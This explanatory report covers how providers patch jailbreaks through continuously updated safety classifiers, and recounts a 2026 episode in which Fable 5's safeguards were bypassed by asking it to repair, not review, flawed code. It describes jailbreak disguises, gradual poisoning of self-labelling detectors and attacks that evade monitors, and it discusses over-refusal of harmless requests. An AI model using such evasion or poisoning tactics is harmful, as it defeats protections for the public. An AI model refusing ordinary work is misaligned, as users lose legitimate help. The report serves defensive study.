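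The last condition is that each failure does limited damage. If attackers usually try a new jailbreak on something minor first, such as getting the model to swear, the provider may see the technique before anyone uses it for something dangerous. The provider also has more time if the attacker needs dozens of answers, as Anthropic assumes for weapons.

In the earlier example, the altered strategy succeeds 256 times in 10,000, so an attacker needs an average of 39 attempts for one success. Someone who needs 40 separate answers, and has to start again for each, would make about 1,560 attempts. The provider would probably close their account after that many flagged prompts, and every success would give the provider another example to imitate. The attacker would need far fewer attempts if they found wording that worked on all 40 questions.

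Someone who needs only one answer has much better odds. If the attempts are independent, 100 tries with the altered strategy give about a 93% chance of at least one success. With the original strategy, which succeeds 16 times in 10,000 after the update, the chance is still about 15%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may not be enough on its own where a single harmful output can cause substantial damage.

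## Updating safety classifiers continuously from live traffic

A patched classifier becomes less effective over time because people invent new jailbreaks and ask about new subjects, so the prompts it receives look less like the ones it learned from. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift. Peng and colleagues tested a single round of patching, but a provider has to keep patching for as long as it runs the model. Several research groups have tried to make this routine by having the classifier learn from the traffic it screens.

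### How quickly a detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the decline using dated prompts from February to December 2023. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat. They took about 900 of the jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection after checking its labels by hand.

Most of the other jailbreaks are simulated traffic. The researchers took archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first. The rest favoured jailbreaks gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might choose. They then added a harmful question to each jailbreak. The dates therefore show when jailbreaks were popular on a public website, which may differ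 from when a provider would have seen them in its logs.

They trained a detector on the first month of data, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They compared it with two detectors retrained every week on all the data so far. One used correct labels from people, and the other used its own labels.

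| Updates after the first month | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones and cost nothing to produce.

### Why a classifier can teach itself

A classifier can learn from its own answers as long as jailbreaks change gradually. Suppose a detector blocks prompts that score above 0.5. It gives a familiar jailbreak 0.99, a reworded version from April 0.85, and a further reworded version from June 0.4. Without retraining, the detector lets the June version through. But if the April version is added to the training data with the detector's correct label, the retrained detector may give the June version 0.8. Piet and colleagues found that the detector's confidence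 in new jailbreaks fell slowly enough for this to work.

The same process reinforces mistakes when a jailbreak changes too much at once. If the detector gives the first new version a score of 0.4, it labels that version harmless. The next round of training uses that label, which makes the detector more confident that similar prompts are harmless.

Piet and colleagues found several conditions in which this seems to have happened. When the detector started with only one week of human labels and was retrained weekly on its own labels, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at 1% false positives, compared with 2.0% for a detector that was never retrained. With monthly retraining, it missed 3.3%. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save computing power, raised the misses from 0.2% to 2.2%, probably because the detector mislabels uncertain examples most often.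 The researchers ran each variation only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

The method may also work less well on a provider's real traffic, where jailbreaks are much rarer than in this dataset, which is one-sixth jailbreaks. If only 100 of every million prompts were jailbreaks, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless prompts. About ten of every eleven prompts it flagged would be harmless, and retraining on those labels could teach it to block more harmless prompts.

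### A second monitor for unfamiliar attacks

Piet and colleagues built a separate system, called active monitoring, for jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. It ignores the style of the prompt and tests whether the suspected jailbreak works on other questions:

1. A moderation tool checks whether the model's answer was harmful. If it wasn't, the monitor stops there.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the text around it.
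3. The monitor puts ten other harmful questions into the same surrounding text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor labels the text a universal jailbreak.

The questions cover different kinds of harm because a model sometimes answers the original question again instead of the new one. Ten harmful answers about the same subject would therefore not show that the jailbreak is universal.

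On the main dataset the monitor was worse than the retrained detector. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. But it did much better than the detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that neither system had seen, catching 59% of the prompts from one and 40% from the other, compared with 12% and 9% for the detector. The monitor's false positive rate is too high for its labels to go straight into the training data, so the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training set.

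### Updating whenever a prompt looks unusual

Retraining weekly leaves a new jailbreak open for up to a week. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a guard that updates itself as soon as it receives an unusual prompt. They developed it with Transurban, a toll road company that was replacing a menu-based customer assistant with one built on a language model. They first showed that an 8-billion-weight version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of a set of harmful requests in plain English but only 12% of the same requests in Base64, a common way of encoding text.

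AdaptiveGuard represents each prompt as a list of numbers. It measures how far the prompt is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data, and uses the smaller distance. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much prompts normally vary. If one of the numbers averages 10 and typically varies by 2, a prompt with a value of 16 is 3 units away, but it is only 1 unit away if the number typically varies by 6. The guard treats a prompt as out-of-distribution, or unlike its training data, if its distance is greater than that of 99% of the training prompts.

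This trigger caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten techniques, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. But the guard had already been trained to treat 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection as unusual, so some of the techniques may not have been entirely new to it.

Each detected prompt then triggers a small training update using low-rank adaptation, the method Peng and colleagues used for their guard. The guard is a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million weights, so an update takes about 0.6 seconds. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a technique, but up to 38 for the hardest techniques.

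Frequent updates can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Yang and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful prompts caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After the updates, the guard's F1 score on ordinary prompts was about 85%, almost the same as before. Retraining all the weights instead gave a score of 80%. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights in place, which helps preserve what the guard learned in earlier training.

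Yang and colleagues also updated a single guard on all ten techniques in sequence, and it blocked every test prompt. They conclude that it remembered the earlier techniques. But as they describe the test, they measured performance on each technique after training on that technique, which would not show whether the guard later forgot it. These results also include no harmless prompts, so they don't show whether the guard had started to block too much.

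The updates used only jailbreaks, but in real use, harmless prompts can be unusual too. One of the ten techniques translates the request into Zulu, so a guard that treated every unusual prompt as an attack could learn to block harmless prompts written in Zulu.

### A loop in a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete system of this kind, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). Since April 2026, SESG has been the main way that the Shenzhen company Sangfor Technologies updates its commercial safety classifier, which has 1.7 billion weights and screens both requests and answers. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the lead author was an intern there, so the company has an interest in the results.

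#### Finding a gap

SESG responds when the classifier fails because attackers have found a new disguise for a familiar kind of harm, or because people are asking openly about a harmful subject it never learned. Sangfor's security team finds new disguises through customers, its own testing, research papers and forums. Customers also report most of the missing subjects. For example, a bank might notice that the classifier allows requests for gambling advice.

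SESG also looks for missing subjects that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar conversations in the training data, and calculates:

novelty score = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training samples

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the conversations are unrelated. If the ten nearest matches to a question about bank fees all have a similarity of 0.9, the question's novelty score is 0.1. A question about betting systems might have five matches at 0.6 and five at 0.5, which gives a score of (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.45.

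SESG sets the threshold so that 99% of the training samples, each compared with the others, fall below it. If the threshold is 0.3, SESG keeps the betting question for further checks. About one in a hundred ordinary conversations would also exceed this threshold, so SESG groups similar conversations and alerts the security team only when a group has at least 30. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless new subject or noise.

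#### Making and checking the examples

Once the team confirms a gap, it gives SESG a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the gap is a new disguise, the models derive rules for rewriting text in that style and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. This resembles jailbreak proliferation, except that SESG also disguises harmless requests.

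For a new subject, every harmless example is about the same subject as the harmful ones. In the category for dangerous safety advice, a harmful example tells people to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave. A classifier that has learned only to recognise mentions of gas leaks can't distinguish the two.

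SESG checks the format and label of each example, using rules based on the team's description of the gap. It also checks the batch as a whole. Examples of a new disguise must cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories, and 20–30% of the harmless ones must be close to the boundary. SESG sends anything that fails back for repair.

#### Concentrating on the current classifier's mistakes

The deployed classifier judges each remaining example eight times. SESG counts an example as hard if the classifier ever gets it wrong or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. SESG keeps every hard example and adds up to one easy example for every four hard ones on the side the classifier handles worse, and up to one for every two on the side it handles better.

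Suppose the classifier mostly lets the new threat through, so 1,200 harmful and 400 harmless examples are hard. SESG keeps all 1,600 and adds 300 easy harmful examples and 200 easy harmless ones. The added harmless examples, which the classifier already handles well, are meant to keep it from overcorrecting and blocking everything on the subject.

#### Training and release

SESG trains a new classifier from the original base model, using the examples from every round so far. This protects against forgetting, because the old examples are still there. It also lets Sangfor discard a bad round completely, but the training set keeps growing.

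The next step depends on the new classifier's F1 scores, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. If it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one, it is ready for release. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new examples. In all other cases, SESG adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed harm more than false alarms. After a second failure, the security team takes over.

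### What SESG achieved

A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning. The security team spends about 2 of these hours confirming the gap and preparing the examples. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, so SESG is roughly two to six times as fast. But the 16 to 24 hours begin only when the team starts to confirm a threat, and Ming and colleagues list release review among the factors that now limit speed. An attack could therefore keep working for much longer than a day.

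Between April and June 2026, Sangfor identified 15 threats, and SESG closed 14 of them without the security team taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. The team had previously managed three or four threats a month.

Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats. The table shows F1 scores.

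| Threat | Before SESG | After its own round | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

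The scores show little sign of forgetting, since none fell by more than about half a point after its own round. Scores on six general safety benchmarks also stayed about the same or improved. AdaptiveGuard did well on the disguises but never updated itself on false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, because it did not flag those prompts as unusual.

The improvement over the original classifier is partly a result of how Sangfor chose the test cases. Most were harmful prompts that the classifier had let through or harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, so its starting scores were bound to be low. Comparisons with other companies' guards are also difficult because Sangfor's categories follow the content rules where its product operates. For example, one test prompt assumes that Chongqing is a South Korean city, and a guard that allows this prompt isn't necessarily a bad one.

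Ming and colleagues also tested the final classifier on three published attacks, where its F1 scores were 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, so precision is automatically 100% and F1 is higher than the detection rate. A score of 92.4 means the classifier caught about 86% of the attacks. One of the ordinary guards, which nobody had updated for these threats, scored 91.4 on the same set.

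When the researchers trained only on the hard gambling examples, the F1 score was 90.1, compared with 98.6 for SESG's usual mixture. Swapping the two proportions of easy examples lowered F1 to 94.0 and raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 8.0%. But training on all 4,000 examples gave an F1 of 97.3, and for role-play the full set did as well as the selected one. The main benefit of the selection is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round.

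Reinforcement learning raised the classifier's role-play score from 93.5 to 98.4 and helped with the four earlier threats. The score on disguised mathematics, which the classifier had not yet learned, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This is only one case, but it suggests that tuning a classifier closely to known threats can make it worse at catching unfamiliar ones.

### Updating rules instead of weights

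A provider can also update written instructions or a collection of examples without changing the weights. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another step turns the failure into a general rule that describes the warning signs and the right response. For later tasks, the system finds up to three relevant rules, along with the broader rules that cover them, and adds them all to the agent's system prompt.

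Le and colleagues tested this with an automated attacker that kept revising its prompts. The attacker succeeded against 98% of harmful requests when the agent had no defence, 97.9% when Llama Guard 3 protected it, and 17.8% when the growing set of rules did. In a test with a different attacker and model, the overall success rate was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% when the researchers stopped adding rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when they kept adding them. The early rules therefore produced much of the reduction, but continued updating lowered the rate further.

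*GuardrailAgent* keeps separate collections of jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies, and typical harmful answers. It regularly searches for new datasets and research papers. When its output check catches an attack that its input check missed, it saves the prompt for future comparison. Starting with empty collections, it detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after about 90 harmful prompts. The models it protected, including GPT-3.5, were old and had weak safeguards of their own.

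Like other system prompt edits, the rules in Self-Evolving Defense take effect without retraining but work only if the model follows them. Le and colleagues also expect their method to be weaker against attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures.

*DARWIN* is closer to SESG because it retrains the guard's weights. In each round, its attacker disguises harmful and harmless requests to make the guard misjudge them. The guard then trains on the disguised and plain versions together. Unlike SESG, *DARWIN* continues from the previous round's weights, so it doesn't repeat all the earlier training. But a mistake the guard learns in one round can carry over into the next.

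### Poisoned updates

An attacker can try to corrupt any system that learns from its users, as Huang and colleagues did with jailbreak proliferation. Self-labelling seems especially exposed, because an attacker could send a series of prompts that gradually approach a jailbreak, each just below the threshold. The detector would label them harmless and train on them. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, so their results don't show how well it would resist such an attack.

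*GuardrailAgent* has a similar weakness in its outside sources. It uses a dataset's popularity as a rough sign of its quality, so someone could try to promote a dataset that labels harmless prompts as jailbreaks. Sangfor still requires its security team to confirm every threat before SESG starts training. This step takes time, but Ming and colleagues keep it because it makes the loop harder to poison.

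Updates can also go wrong without an attacker. When Le and colleagues let their system keep learning during harmless tasks, the judge sometimes misclassified a legitimate step as harmful, such as paying an investigator through a site on the dark web. The system then wrote rules that blocked similar legitimate tasks. The agent scored 66.9% on harmless work without rules, 64.7% with a fixed set of rules, and 63.1% when the system kept adding rules. The loss is small, but it could build up if nobody removes the bad rules.

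### Attacks that never enter the loop

These systems can't learn from attacks they don't detect. *GuardrailAgent* learns nothing from a live attack that gets past both of its checks. Active monitoring stops if the moderation tool classifies the answer as harmless, which could happen when a jailbreak makes the model answer in code. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can miss an attack that develops over a long conversation.

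The number of attempts also matters. Someone who keeps a new technique private and uses it twenty times would not reach SESG's minimum of 30 on their own.

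## The Claude Fable 5 patch of June 2026

Providers rarely explain their jailbreak patches in public, but Anthropic had to explain one in June 2026. The US government forced it to take Claude Fable 5 offline over a reported bypass. While Anthropic built a fix, it argued about the flaw with officials and outside experts.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners, for defensive security work. Anthropic says the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using those abilities. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch.

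Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a similar source for the weaker claim that the government knew of the release and did not object.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Citing other media reports, Nolan (2026) writes in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials himself. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

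The administration and Anthropic describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The written order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

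The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter cited export control law but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

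The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor and former White House adviser, interprets the full shutdown as the administration's real goal. Officials have described the order as a last resort. In July the head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

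### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

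*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in someone else's software. Moussouris argues that finding, fixing and testing are what defenders do every day, and she refuses to call the technique a bypass. But Fable 5 did work that its safeguards had just blocked, so the technique was a jailbreak in the sense used here, though perhaps a harmless one.

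Officials described a much more serious workaround, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Moussouris's account does not support this. Kahn notes that the technique Moussouris describes did not unlock the ability Mythos became notable for, which is finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack on its own. However, Moussouris was writing about one report, so her account cannot establish what the other companies found.

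More than 100 security professionals backed Moussouris in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security. The letter is good evidence that many defenders wanted the model back, but it provides little evidence about Amazon's findings because, as Moussouris acknowledges, her colleagues had not read the report.

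Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was correct, it would help explain the 90-minute deadline.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the one exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it.

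If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability and would get the lowest rating on the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed. The result for Kimi K2.7 is especially important because Moonshot AI has published that model's weights. Someone who has downloaded them can keep looking for such flaws whatever happens to Fable 5, and neither Moonshot AI nor the US government can take the copy back. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore left attackers able to find such flaws, although it did take a stronger tool from defenders.

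Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, six that any good model can find and four that only a Mythos-class model can find. If researchers test a jailbreak on only the six easy ones, weaker models will match Fable 5 and the jailbreak will seem to add nothing. An attacker who uses the same jailbreak on the whole program might find all ten. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it does not report trying the technique on harder code.

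### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic attributes the bypass to how it sets its cybersecurity classifiers. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very safe to get through. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose clearly harmful requests score above 0.8 and Anthropic sets the classifier's blocking threshold at 0.5. If an attacker rewords a request to lower its score from 0.6 to 0.45, the classifier lets it through, but what the attacker gets was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, while narrow and universal jailbreaks get clearly harmful requests past the classifier. On June 30, Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor and said nobody had found a universal one.

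Anthropic nevertheless trained an improved classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. According to the company, the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it tested or how much it varied the wording.

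The figure applies only to the reported technique. Peng and colleagues' best defence was weaker against altered strategies, and the new classifier may well do worse against people who adapt the technique. Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But about 99 blocked requests would make the account conspicuous, and the one reply that got through might be useless.

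Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. Anthropic says publicly available models can do this without a bypass, so a user whose request triggers the new classifier may still get the flaws found and repaired. This makes sense if the aim is to restrict access to what only Fable 5 can do, rather than to stop people from finding these particular flaws.

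Researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its approval carries some weight. However, the wording is Anthropic's, and it also covers the old safeguards, which the Amazon researchers had got past, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier helped.

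Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. She says in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this happened, and that most organisations needing help will never qualify for Mythos 5. Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives and later loosened some of Fable 5's safeguards.

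### Restoring access

The government let Mythos 5 back first, approving it on June 26 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it is protected mainly by restricting who can use it, and a short list of known organisations is easier to approve than a classifier that has to withstand anyone.

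The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who is not supposed to have it. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1, with access through the large cloud companies to follow. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

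In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. In Lutnick's letter to the company, quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, the department keeps the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards.

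The controls lasted 18 days, longer than the one to ten days that Anthropic allows for adjusting a classifier. That period also included the review of Amazon's evidence, testing by CAISI and negotiations in Washington, so the retraining itself may have taken less time. Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready.

### Whether every jailbreak can be fixed

On June 13, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A source close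 to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take Fable 5 down.

The deadline may explain part of the conflict between these accounts. Even with Amazon's report, Anthropic could not have built, tested and deployed a new classifier in 90 minutes. It could have withdrawn the model, as the government wanted, or made a cruder change such as lowering a threshold. If Anthropic declined to withdraw the model while it investigated, it could honestly say that it had not refused a fix, while officials could honestly say that it had done neither of the things they asked.

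The administration had a reasonable argument for acting before it knew how serious the flaw was. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was dangerous and, according to Sacks, had lobbied for the government to regulate it as a cyberweapon. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, and within days of its release outsiders had bypassed some of its safeguards. Nobody could yet be sure what else the technique would make the model do. A pause of a few days would have limited users' access, while a serious attack might have been impossible to undo. Anthropic later managed to block the technique, which suggests that asking for a fix was not unreasonable.

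WIRED, however, reported a demand that the guardrails be impossible to circumvent, which goes much further than fixing one flaw. Axios similarly wrote that one option for ending the dispute was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models. The blogger thezvi quotes that line in *The Once And Future Fable #3* and replies that no such option exists, because people can jailbreak any model. Anthropic also says that making a model fully robust is probably impossible.

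The technical case against the larger demand is strong. No classifier generalises perfectly, as CNAS argues, and cybersecurity adds a harder problem because a programmer repairing her own software and an attacker studying stolen code can send exactly the same text. Unless something else about the account or conversation distinguishes them, a classifier cannot block the attacker without also blocking the programmer. This is why Moussouris says nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic was able to block it with the June classifier, but with the kind of side effect she predicted.

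According to CNAS, an automated search method that UK AISI developed in February 2026 made jailbreaks of closed models easier to find. In April, UK AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for another model, GPT-5.5.

The administration did not restrict GPT-5.5. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level that Mythos had set. On this view, a small flaw in a very capable model's safeguards can matter more than a large one in a weaker model's, because nobody knows what else the small flaw might allow. Anthropic and the security experts judged the jailbreak by what it had obtained, which weaker models could also provide. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which the experts also questioned whether code review should count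 as an offensive ability.

Testing could have settled much of this disagreement. If CAISI had tried Amazon's technique on difficult, previously unseen code and compared the results with GPT-5.5's and Kimi K2.7's, officials would have known whether the technique gave users any capability that only Mythos had. Finding no gain would have supported leaving Fable 5 online while Anthropic retrained the classifier. A large gain would have justified withdrawing the model at once, even though some later jailbreak would probably get past the repaired version.

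## Over-blocking and regressions caused by rushed safety fixes

The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 stopped the technique in Amazon's report, but it also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. A fix can cause other regressions, such as weaker answers or customer software that stops working. The people affected usually had nothing to do with the jailbreak, and a provider in a hurry has less time to notice these problems.

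### Why a quick fix blocks too much

A provider that retrains a classifier overnight may have no harmless examples written in the jailbreak's style. The classifier may then learn to block prompts because of their style, much as GPT-3.5 came to refuse harmless questions placed inside old jailbreak prompts.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion weights refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks, with role-play openings or hypothetical framings, 17.5% of the time. The researchers tried each request four times. If the refusals had been random, fewer than one request in a thousand would have been refused all four times, but about 9% were. The refusals therefore cluster on particular requests, and someone who writes one of those gains little by asking again.

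Single words can have the same effect. "How to kill a Python process" is a question about stopping a running program, but *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that it contains the phrase "how to kill a python". *Safe Transformer* (2026) adds a component to a model to decide whether each request is safe. On XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 dangerous prompts, the model refused 199 of the dangerous prompts but also 170 of the harmless ones, including the Python question.

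Lowering a threshold is quicker than retraining, but almost all traffic near the threshold is harmless. If 0.05% of exchanges score above 0.8 and 0.2% score above 0.6, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 quadruples the number of flags.

OpenAI had a similar problem with written instructions. Its coding tool, Codex, uses a model called Guardian, which follows a prompt to judge whether the coding agent's actions are dangerous. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a developer's blog post, OpenAI changed that prompt on July 9, 2026, and Guardian began treating routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old prompt on July 13 and, in release notes quoted in the post, called the change a "prompting regression".

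### How many flags are correct

When misuse is rare, most flags are mistakes, as in the earlier example of a detector retrained on its own labels. Take a provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day. At a flag rate of 0.38%, which Anthropic measured on a small sample with its 2025 system, the classifier stops 38,000 exchanges a day. At 0.05%, the rate for the 2026 system on live traffic, it stops 5,000. The share of those flags that are correct is:

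share correct = misuse caught / all flags

The true rate of misuse is unknown, so the table tries three values and assumes that the classifier catches 95% of the misuse.

| Assumed rate of misuse | Misuse per day | Caught per day | Share correct at 38,000 flags | Share correct at 5,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 0.25% | 1.9% |
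| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 2.5% | 19% |

Even with the highest rate of misuse and the lower flag rate, 4,050 of the 5,000 flags each day are mistakes. How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If flagged questions go to a slightly weaker model, most users will cope. If the provider banned accounts after a single flag, about 98 of every 100 bans would be mistakes with misuse at 1 in 100,000, even at the lower flag rate.

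Detectors that look good in research papers can be far too sensitive for a service handling 10 million exchanges a day. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes one that wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts, on average, across seven tests. At that volume, 1.5% would be 150,000 mistakes a day. The average is also lowered by mathematics and programming tests on which the detector made no errors. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it wrongly flagged 2.9% to 6.1%, depending on the model it was protecting.

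Providers also count flags in different units. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, less than 5%, is a share of sessions, each of which can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, a session of 20 exchanges would have about a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. Someone who works with the model all day would therefore see interventions much more often than someone who asks one question.

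### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic, for example, blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. In early July 2026, it published the four categories it uses to decide what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
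| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow, although the margin still catches some |

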